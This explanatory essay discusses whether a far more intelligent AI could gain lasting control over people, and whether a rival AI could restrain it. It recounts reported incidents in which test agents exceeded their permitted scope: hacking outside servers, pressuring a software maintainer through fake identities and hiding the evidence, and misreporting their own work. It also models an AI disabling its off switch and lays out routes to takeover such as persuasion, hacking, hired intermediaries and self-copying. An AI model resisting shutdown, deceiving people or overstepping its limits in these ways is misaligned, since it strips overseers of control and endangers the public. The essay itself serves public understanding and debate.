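# Could superintelligent machines dominate people, and would a counter-system of equal intelligence stop them?

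## The scenario, the proposed safeguard and the terms

The popular claim that "machines will enslave us" means, more exactly, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more intelligent than people could gain lasting control over them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% of American adults feared that AI could threaten civilisation, and a Politico poll of September 2026 put the share at 63%. Scientists and philosophers have argued about the claim since the middle of the twentieth century. Some of them hope to counter such a system with a second, equally intelligent one.

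The exact version of the claim requires both lasting control and a large difference in general ability. It does not require robots with bodies, hatred of people or even consciousness. Lasting control is a demanding requirement, because it means that nobody could end the takeover. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a way onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. OpenAI lost control of them for that time, but it found out and moved to contain them, so the episode was not a takeover in this sense.

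### Four outcomes

Lasting control by machines could mean at least four different futures, and arguments about one of them often pass for arguments about another.

The outcome in the slogan is enslavement, in which machines force people to work for them because human labour or human bodies supply something the machines need. The film *The Matrix* is a familiar example. A system that could build better workers than people might not benefit from this arrangement.

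Under subjection, machines make the decisions that matter and people live within the limits those decisions set, but nobody needs people's work. A household pet lives in roughly this way. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm obey so literally that they stop people from doing almost anything. People under subjection may not even notice it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, imagined a benign future in which unaltered people keep "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

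In displacement, machines take over the land, energy and materials that people depend on, without using or governing people. At the extreme, people die out. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared this to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill even though the engineer in charge has nothing against ants. Vinge counted extinction among the possible results of superhuman machines, and thought it might not be the most frightening one.

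In slow dependence, people hand over one task after another, each time for a good reason, until they cannot take the tasks back. Unlike in the other three, nobody seizes anything. A hospital that has moved its records, rotas and drug doses into software cannot quickly return to paper, even though no one decided to make the hospital dependent on it.

The differences matter for any safeguard. A safeguard that responds only to hostile acts will miss slow dependence. One against extinction has to work the first time. One powerful enough to prevent subjection by a machine might end up governing people itself.

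### Butler, Turing and Good

The idea that machines could come to dominate people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. He saw a line of descent from the lever to the great steamships of his day, and thought machines were evolving far faster than plants and animals had. In his account, usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect has been for human beings. He believed people were building the creature that would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth".

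Butler foresaw machines domesticating people, who would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably live better than before, since owners on the whole treat their animals well. His tone seems partly satirical, as he included sheep and cattle among the fortunate animals and claimed that the eating of meat had added to their happiness. He argued that machines would be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make new ones, so neither race could do without the other. But he recognised that this argument would hold only until machines could reproduce without people, and he thought people would be eager to help them do so.

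By the end of the letter, Butler had moved from the future to the present. He wrote that more men every day were "bound down as slaves" to tend machines, and he called for every machine to be destroyed. If his readers thought this impossible, he added, that proved their servitude had begun. Within a few pages, Butler moves between enslavement, subjection and slow dependence without noting the change. He does not include extinction, because he assumed the machines would still need people.

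Nine years later, in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, Butler mostly emphasized slow dependence. In one passage, people must choose between giving up the machines their numbers have come to rely on, which would cause a great deal of suffering now, and "seeing ourselves gradually superseded by our own creatures", and many seem inclined to accept the second. The inhabitants of Erewhon choose the first and ban machinery.

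Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the foundation of computer science, took up *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists the talk as an early description of a rapid passage from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so they would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". People should therefore expect the machines to take control eventually, as Butler had described. In a radio broadcast the same year, he said that people might still keep the machines under control, perhaps by cutting their power at critical moments, but he thought that the human species would feel greatly humbled even so. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. He gave reasons why machines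 would become more capable than people, but not why they would use that capability to rule.

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described the mechanism that most later writers start from. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, and according to Muehlhauser he had already published a version of the argument in 1959. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would not need to invent anything more, provided the machine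 was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote this passage tend to leave out the proviso, as Gizmodo pointed out, along with the paper's first sentence, in which Good declares that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought that humanity needed the machine, and he expected people to learn how to control it by asking it. This is odd, because the advice is worth having only if the machine is already willing to give it honestly, and people have less cause to fear a machine that willing. Vinge, who did quote the proviso, complained that Good had not pursued the consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

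Neither author's argument depends on his predicted dates, but the dates are a reason for caution. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and no one did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### The terms

Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what writers now call a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator does long division better than any person, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can do little else. Vinge distinguished two ways a mind might surpass ours. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality running much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Speed alone may not produce the second kind; he doubted that a thousand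 years of a dog's thinking would add up to a single human insight. "Equal intelligence" is therefore less simple than it sounds, because two machines could match each other in speed and differ greatly in quality.

Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. Suppose a satellite navigation program's only aim is to shorten journeys, and it sends lorries down a village lane past the school gate. The program is working as its makers wrote it, but they did not want lorries sent that way.

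An instrumental goal is one that a system or a person pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. A school-leaver who hasn't chosen a career still has reason to save money and stay healthy, since both will be useful whatever she decides. The usual examples for a machine are staying switched on and gaining resources.

The most obvious resource a machine could use is compute, the hardware and processing time available to it. More hardware lets the same program do more work in the same time, so two identical copies of a program may be very unequal opponents if one has ten times the hardware of the other.

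Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system that affects them. A company can lose control of ordinary software in a similar way. It may want to replace its payroll program but be unable to, because none of its current staff understand the program and employees still have to be paid on time. This can happen even though the program has no malice and little or no intelligence.

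Each of these things occurs separately in ordinary life without much harm, as when a driver overrules the navigation program and takes the main road. The fear is that they will occur together. A misaligned superintelligence that treats its own survival and its supply of compute as instrumental goals would have a reason to bring about loss of control, and might be able to do so. A rogue system is an AI system that acts against its overseers' intentions and resists correction.

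### The safeguard and the positions on it

The proposed safeguard is a counter-system, a second AI system of comparable intelligence built to watch the first and to restrain or disable it if it goes rogue. Because its abilities match the first system's, it could follow plans too fast or too complex for people to follow, and act against those plans in time.

A counter-system is attractive partly because the two older alternatives are weak. The first is confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman devices and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which the reader is a prisoner at home, with limited access to outside data, and the jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner does a year of thinking in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and over some years of thinking would surely find a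 way out. The second alternative is to build rules into the machine. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to work would leave the machine clearly less able than rivals without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous kind. A counter-system seems to avoid at least the objection to confinement, because the jailer would think as fast as the prisoner.

There are four main positions on this question, and some people hold more than one. The first is that domination is a real danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro hold this view, as did Hawking. They think a machine could threaten people merely by pursuing a goal to which people are an obstacle, even if it didn't hate people or enjoy power.

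Others reply that domination does not follow from intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection gave humans their desire to dominate, and that a designed machine need not share it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun sees no reason to build machines with a drive for self-preservation.

LeCun is also the best-known proponent of a third position, that people can deal with a rogue AI system by building another one, a counter-system, to stop it. The two views are harder to reconcile than they may seem, because a counter-system is necessary only if some very intelligent machine might go wrong, and useful only if it does not go wrong in the same way. Someone who holds both views has to explain why one machine would go wrong and the other would not. One natural answer is that the rogue system has a malicious or careless maker and the counter-system does not.

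The fourth position is that a counter-system moves the problem elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent machines that people have set against each other might instead make a deal that leaves people out. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American defence computer and its Soviet counterpart take control of the world together. The objection holds even if the machines do not conspire, because a counter-system able to defeat a superintelligence would itself be a superintelligence, and Good's proviso about docility would apply to it as well. If its makers bind it with strict rules to keep it docile, they face Vinge's difficulty again, because the rogue system it has to beat may be under no such rules.

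## The case that a far more intelligent system could dominate people

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, has defended its most disputed step. In outline it runs as follows:

1. People can build AI systems far more intelligent than themselves.
2. The goals of such a system may differ from what people want.
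3. Most goals give a system reasons to resist shutdown and to gain resources.
4. A system far more intelligent than people can turn its intelligence into power over them.
5. So people may lose control of such a system for good.

The conclusion, in the last line, is only that people may lose control, so examples of clever machines that behave well do not refute it. An opponent has to either deny a premise or accept all of them and show that the remaining danger is too small to matter.

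### Building the system and giving it a goal

Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, is one way a superintelligence might come about. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) discusses a doubt about whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. Intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities with no overall amount, in which case a machine could beat people at one task after another without ever being "more intelligent" than they are. The paper's reply, following Bostrom, is that one can at least imagine a being with human thoughts that thinks a trillion times faster. The paper also argues that the danger does not require superintelligence. If people put millions of human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, a conflict between those systems and people could destroy humanity. This makes it easier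 to accept that people could build something dangerous, but the argument then also has to assume that the millions of systems would work against people and not mainly against each other.

Language models become predictably more accurate as developers use more compute to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. Cappelen and colleagues cite this as evidence that such systems are on the way. Sceptics reply that scaling will not produce the ability to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train on. Cappelen and colleagues think these difficulties matter more for the next few decades than for the few thousand years they consider. That is a fair answer to the claim that powerful AI is impossible, but it is less useful for deciding what to do in the next ten years.

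Bostrom (2012) argued in *The superintelligent will* that greater intelligence would not necessarily give a machine better goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A machine might understand human morality perfectly without having the goal of acting on it, much as a historian can know a religion thoroughly without belonging to it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a system whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Such a system might try to turn the Earth into hardware for the calculation.

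The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will make. In a public exchange in 2019, the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell argued that developers give machines the wrong goals all the time, because they write down an objective, treat it as complete and let the machine maximise it. One of his examples was a social media service that chooses posts to get the most clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before. Russell thought this proved his point, because a company full of capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions and had needed to replace it.

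Cappelen and colleagues also argue that even a well-made AI worker will favour some people at the expense of others, because companies want AI workers that promote their own success and are already in conflict with one another. This makes conflict between AI systems and people likely. But when a machine serves one company against the public, people are dominating other people. It becomes machine domination only if the company also loses the ability to correct the machine.

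### The coffee-fetching robot

People find the premise about shutdown hardest to believe, because it seems to give machines a survival instinct that nobody put there. In the 2019 exchange, Russell answered this objection with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. He described it as a toy "MDP", or Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to collect the most reward on average.

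Let the robot receive a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not. There is a probability q that someone switches it off on the way. Before it sets out, the robot can disable the switch at a cost e, which might stand for lost time or a risk of spilling the coffee. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 1 − q, so its expected reward is 1 − q. If it disables the switch it is sure to deliver, and its expected reward is 1 − e. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever

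1 − e > 1 − q, which is the same as q > e.

Suppose the chance of shutdown is 5% and disabling the switch reduces the robot's payoff by 0.01. The robot's expected payoff is 0.99 if it disables the switch and 0.95 if it doesn't, so it disables the switch. If the chance of shutdown is only 0.5%, the expected payoff from leaving the switch alone is 0.995, so the robot leaves it alone.

In Russell's own version, the robot has a button that switches off the human, and it loses nothing by pressing it. Since e is zero, any chance that the human will shut the robot down, however small, is enough reason to press the button. The robot does so because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, and the calculation includes no desire for power or fear of death.

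The robot has more reason to disable the switch when its task is bigger. If it expects to deliver N cups, and a shutdown at the start would lose all of them, it gains from disabling the switch whenever qN > e. For a thousand cups, a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown justifies giving up as much as one cup to disable the switch. This is why writers on the subject worry most about open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

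The cost e also depends on the machine's intelligence. It covers everything that counts against interfering, including the chance that the attempt fails or that people notice and retaliate. A clumsy robot would face a high e and would do better to leave the switch alone. A more capable system may find methods that take less effort and are harder to notice, so that interfering becomes the better choice even though its goal and the chance of shutdown are the same. A system could therefore behave well for years while it is weak and stop when it becomes stronger, without any change in its goal.

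LeCun replied that competent designers would include a safeguard in the objective. In the model, a penalty p for touching the switch changes the condition to q > e + p. For a single cup, a penalty of 1 ensures that the condition is never met, because no probability exceeds 1. Outside the model, designers would have to word the penalty to cover every way of preventing a shutdown, such as hiding from the person with the switch or talking them out of using it. Russell doubted that anyone could write down the right objective in advance. He preferred machines that are uncertain what people want and leave alone whatever they are unsure about.

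The same reasoning applies to resources. A robot with a spare battery is more likely to deliver the coffee, and a second coffee machine improves its chances further. Bostrom generalised from such cases to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

Whether this is true of "most goals" is less certain than the coffee example suggests. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine an agent with randomly selected desires. He found that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires. But he did not think the odds were better than even that it would promote its own survival or acquire resources. The agent's destruction may serve a randomly chosen goal just as well as its survival. In their replies to critics,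 Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some of the traditional arguments may fail if one knows nothing about an AI system's goals, but they answer that one does know something about its circumstances. If people keep destroying AI systems and replacing them with better models, and routinely frustrate their goals, those systems have more reason to resist. Developers also choose goals deliberately. They want systems that finish jobs, which a system cannot do if it is switched off. The premise therefore seems better supported for the goals that people would pay for than for goals in general.

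### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Recent tests offer some evidence that an ordinary task can lead a system to exceed limits its overseers took for granted. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests what advanced models can do before their public release. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models worked as agents, each carrying out many steps by itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the open internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

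In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer it was pressuring refused to approve the code. Scientific American reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour on a real person without specific instructions to do so.

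AISI's explanation, which is close to Russell's, is that the agent deceived people as a means to completing its task. But AISI had also made the behaviour easier. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed it was in an exercise. AISI found no resulting harm, and its staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. No agent attacked AISI's own systems, so the episode is evidence of overreach but not of resistance to shutdown.

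OpenAI found a milder form of overreach in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it shelved in September 2026 after planning to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles.

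That difficulty matters more to the argument than the fate of one model, because customers want persistence, and persistence also leads the coffee robot to disable its off switch. OpenAI was still able to withhold the model, which is what control over a system means in practice. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off.

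### From intelligence to power

A system with a reason to resist people still needs a way to do so. It runs on hardware in a data centre, and however intelligent it is, it can affect the world only through a network connection or through people who do what it asks.

Persuasion is the most direct of these means, and researchers have now compared AI systems with highly skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for cash prizes.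 The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

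In the experiment with the most practical outcome, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. But these effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could detect no effect on a new donation.

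Moving a stranger 13 points on a policy, or getting 21 pence for a good cause, is a much smaller effect than making people hand over control. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, and the experiments did not include spoken conversation or friends and colleagues whom the participants already trusted. Averages may also be the wrong measure of the danger, because a system that needs one engineer to open a door can approach thousands of people and rely on the few who agree, as fraudsters do. It still has to reach those people and find one who can open the door, and others can intervene before that happens.

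A system can replace some of this human help by breaking into computers. It may gain data, passwords and computing power to run on, and it may be able to operate whatever the network controls, from bank accounts to pumps. But it can reach only what people have connected, and people can still unplug a machine or cut its power. It also depends on staff to keep the electricity on and replace broken parts, unless it can get robots to do the work.

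A system could pay people to do physical work that it can't do itself. It could earn the money by trading or selling software, then hire contractors who believe they work for an ordinary company. Each contractor might do something harmless, such as renting a warehouse or assembling a part, without knowing the purpose of the whole. This approach is vulnerable because banks can freeze accounts and courts can seize property. The system would need people to keep accepting its claims to money and property, or at least not to notice who is making them.

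New technology could give a system the largest advantage, because its opponents may not understand the weapons or machines it uses. This route also has the heaviest physical demands. New weapons and robots have to be built and tested, since untried designs usually fail in ways that only tests reveal. That requires laboratories and factories, which need materials and, at present, workers. If people automate the factories, they will remove most of the system's dependence on human workers.

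A trained system can also copy itself, which no human group has ever been able to do. A surgeon takes decades to raise and train, but a second copy of a program needs only the hardware to run on. Ten thousand copies would start with identical skills and perhaps identical goals, which might make it easier for them to work together. Agents in the AISI tests helped one another on a small scale. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and instructions, and later agents found and used them. Compute limits copying. Cappelen and colleagues note, in discussing how a ban might work, that the specialised chips for training large models are scarce and very hard to manufacture, which gives people a point at which to intervene.

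Speed strengthens all of these routes, as the throttled persuader shows, but it shortens only the thinking part of a task. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, 80 spent thinking and 20 waiting for parts and test results. A machine that thinks a million times faster would still need about 20 days, so it would finish only about five times sooner. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner would have plenty of time to plan, but any plan that required the jailers to act would move at their pace.

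At present, every route to power passes through people or equipment that people control, which is the best reason to doubt that intelligence alone would be enough. But a system could use one route to make up for the weaknesses of another. It could persuade someone to open an account, use money to hire workers, and run more copies of itself on stolen computing time. There are also fewer human checks as people automate more of the economy, and people are unlikely to restore those checks once they depend on the automation. A far more intelligent system could gain power most easily after people had already handed over much of the physical work.

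### Losing control for good

A takeover that people could reverse would be a more familiar kind of disaster. The argument that it might be permanent is that, like the coffee robot, a system that has gained power and kept its goal still has a reason to prevent a shutdown, and it now has more ways to do so. Defeated nations sometimes recover because they can still inflict losses on the victor. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that deterrence requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power, and people might have no way to deter systems vastly more powerful than they are.

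If recovery is unlikely, prevention has to keep working. Suppose people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control each year, independently of other years. Their chance of keeping control for a thousand years would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Cappelen and colleagues make this point without the figures, arguing that oversight always depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and that small risks add up.

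The total risk could be much lower if safety improves. A yearly risk that began at one in a thousand and halved every ten years would add up to only about 2% over all future time. The dispute is therefore about whether safety methods will improve faster than the systems they have to contain. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety methods to be ahead at some times and behind at others. They think new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to contain them, and that enough such periods would eventually be fatal. They may be right, but nobody has a long enough record to show how often those periods would come or how dangerous each would be.

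They also offer a way to estimate the overall risk, based on four ways humanity might survive: the science proves too hard, people ban the research, the systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the ones that do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Giving each a 50% chance of success puts the risk at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. With a 90% chance of success for each, the risk is 0.01%, and with 10% it is about 66%.

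The inputs are guesses, but the method shows how confident an optimist has to be. To keep the total risk at 5% or below, a person who is 80% sure that nobody will ever build extremely powerful systems must still be at least 75% sure that people would survive them. Cappelen and colleagues put the risk at 5% or more. They accept a critic's point that their method gives an upper bound, since humanity might survive in some way they have not listed. But they count only extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and leave out a future in which AI systems govern and people remain largely free in their personal lives. An estimate of the risk of domination should include that future, which would make the total larger.

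### Whether enslavement would pay

None of this shows that machines would enslave people. Whether a system with some other goal would do so depends on the resources it would take, and a calculation with invented figures illustrates the likely answer.

Suppose a machine can do a day's human work for $2, including electricity, repairs and a share of its purchase price, and a captive who does the same work costs $10 a day to feed, house and guard. The system would then lose $8 a day for each captive it used instead of a machine. Slavery would save it money only if a captive's upkeep cost less than the machine work it replaced.

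That could happen while robots are scarce. A system with few robots might value an extra day of physical work at $40, so a captive who cost $10 a day to hold would save it $30. Butler thought machines would treat people kindly for as long as they needed them, but the same need could equally be a motive for force. The saving would not last, because the system would have an obvious reason to use the labour to build more robots, and captives would no longer save it money once robot work cost less than $10 a day. Even before then, paying or persuading people might be cheaper than forcing them, since willing workers need no guards. It would also avoid the risk of the system revealing itself by capturing people.

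People might still be worth trading with, because two parties can both gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. But this principle, called comparative advantage, does not guarantee anyone a living wage. If machines do a day's work for $2, people who sell the same work cannot expect much more than $2, and they will starve if a day's food costs $5. Income from land or shares would protect them only if the system respected their ownership.

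Cappelen and colleagues use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, in reply to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who had suggested that AI might leave people alive at a very low level of welfare. They argue that if competition for resources led AI systems to push people down to subsistence, it would presumably lead them to push people below it too. So a system competing for land and energy has more reason to displace people than to enslave them. Slavery would remain possible if the system's goal somehow required human servants, or if the people directing it wanted slaves.

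AI systems would lose less by subjecting people than by either alternative. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI systems that take over the Earth and leave people to live, within limits, in something like a wildlife refuge. These people would pose no threat, so the systems would lose only the resources the refuge used, and they might not care about making full use of every acre.

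## The case that intelligence does not bring domination

Sceptics can accept that machines will become as clever as people. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a discussion of the future of science, LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He still expects people to be "their boss", much as a professor directs research students who may be cleverer than the professor. He denies both that a more intelligent machine would want to rule and that people would be unable to stop it.

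### Horns, elephants and orangutans

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them rise in the group and reproduce. But intelligence, like horns and claws, is only a means and doesn't supply a goal. Natural selection gave animals the instinct to survive. Machines have not gone through natural selection, so they can be intelligent without that instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

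Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that even among people, those who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

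This is good evidence that intelligence need not come with a wish to dominate. But it concerns how animals treat their own species, and the greatest danger to orangutans comes from people, who have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil without any wish to dominate them. Russell's coffee robot also disables its off switch without any wish to dominate people.

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun answered that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and asked how else one could explain why orangutans do not dominate. That may be true of animals, in which instincts compete with calculation. But a machine that simply picks the action with the highest expected reward has no separate, weaker kind of motive, so it will disable the switch whenever doing so increases that reward,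 even slightly.

The argument from evolution also fits language models less well than some other machines, because they learn from text that people wrote. The blog essay *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a post in which LeCun himself called them "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the writers of that text. If so, a model might imitate human ambition or fear of death without having evolved either.

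### Four ways to restrain the coffee robot

LeCun gave five replies to Russell's example. One was that people could build a counter-system, a second machine to neutralise the first. The other four concerned the robot itself.

He first pointed out that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This is right for a small task with a clear end. Bostrom had noted in *Superintelligence*, though, that a machine may never be completely certain it has finished. A robot that sees a one-in-a-million chance that it brought the wrong cup still gains slightly by staying switched on to check. Designers could tell it to stop once it is 99% sure, and that would probably be enough for coffee. But customers also want systems that run warehouses or manage investments, and those jobs have no clear end.

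His second reply was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective. He said a car without brakes would kill people, but nobody would be stupid enough to build one. In the coffee model, a penalty of 1 is enough to deter the robot from disabling the switch when it has only one cup to deliver.

A larger job needs a larger penalty. If the robot expects to deliver 1,000 cups and a shutdown at the start would lose them all, a 5% chance of shutdown means an average loss of 50 cups, so a penalty of 1 no longer deters it. A penalty of 1,000 would deter it whatever the chance of shutdown, because the robot has only 1,000 cups to lose. So LeCun is right that a designer who has thought of the switch can easily reverse the robot's choice.

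It is harder to anticipate everything else that would need a penalty. Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a cup and faces a 5% chance of being shut down first. It can talk its owner out of using the switch, which lowers its score by 0.02. The penalty covers only disabling the switch, so the robot's expected score is 0.98 if it talks and 0.95 if it does nothing, and it talks. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the debate, said there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that people would have strong incentives to make money from AI before it was safe enough. Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance.

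LeCun's third reply was that designers do not need perfect foresight if they can add new terms to the objective later. He thought they would be "rather incompetent" not to provide a way to do this. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people in charge of a machine could teach it to behave without rewriting its program.

This is a better answer to Russell than the brakes, but it works only if the machine lets people change its objective. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee will deliver less if its owner changes the objective to tea, so it has the same reason to prevent that change as to prevent a shutdown. Designers would therefore need safeguards from the start against every way the machine could block a correction. There are fewer ways to block a correction than to misbehave in general, but designers would still have to guard against all of them.

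Finally, LeCun argued that machines are physically vulnerable. Even a superintelligent machine must obey physics, and its size and needs expose it to attack. The attacker does not have to be clever, since a virus can kill a person with almost no intelligence. Zador added that a robot that killed people would risk retaliation. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

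Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador's argument is a reason to think extinction is less likely, but it does not rule out subjection. To attack the machine, people would also have to know where it is running and accept losing whatever else depends on the same hardware.

### Laws and corporations

LeCun thought that restraining something more powerful than any individual was an old problem. Societies have long used laws to shape the behaviour of people, and also of corporations and governments, which he called "super-human and super-intelligent entities". He expected machines to be much easier to restrain, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while a law against theft can only deter people from stealing and does not remove their wish for other people's property.

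LeCun's comparison with corporations and governments is less reassuring than he intended, because he conceded that control over them occasionally fails. He considered this a more immediate existential threat than AI. He also claimed that people would have to design a threat to humanity's existence deliberately. Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a counterexample. Nobody created them to endanger humanity, but by his account they began planning for global warming five decades earlier and outwitted everyone else.

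Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, worried that more intelligent agents with the wrong incentives would do more damage. A weak agent does limited, local harm, but a cleverer one can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, leaving people less time to react. Companies also depend on employees who can refuse an order or go to the police, and a machine may do neither.

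Russell took Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks as proof of his point, but it also gives LeCun some support. LeCun called the story unremarkable because every society corrects bad side effects when they appear. Both have a point, since Facebook had not foreseen the term its objective needed, but could change the objective later because its software did nothing to prevent it. Russell added that nobody could switch the platform off because it belonged to a corporation designed to maximise profit, but people, rather than the software, created that obstacle.

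By the end, LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when harm appears. He thought they still disagreed about how likely anyone was to accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective nobody could modify.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually while people remained in control. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and other organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect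 adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

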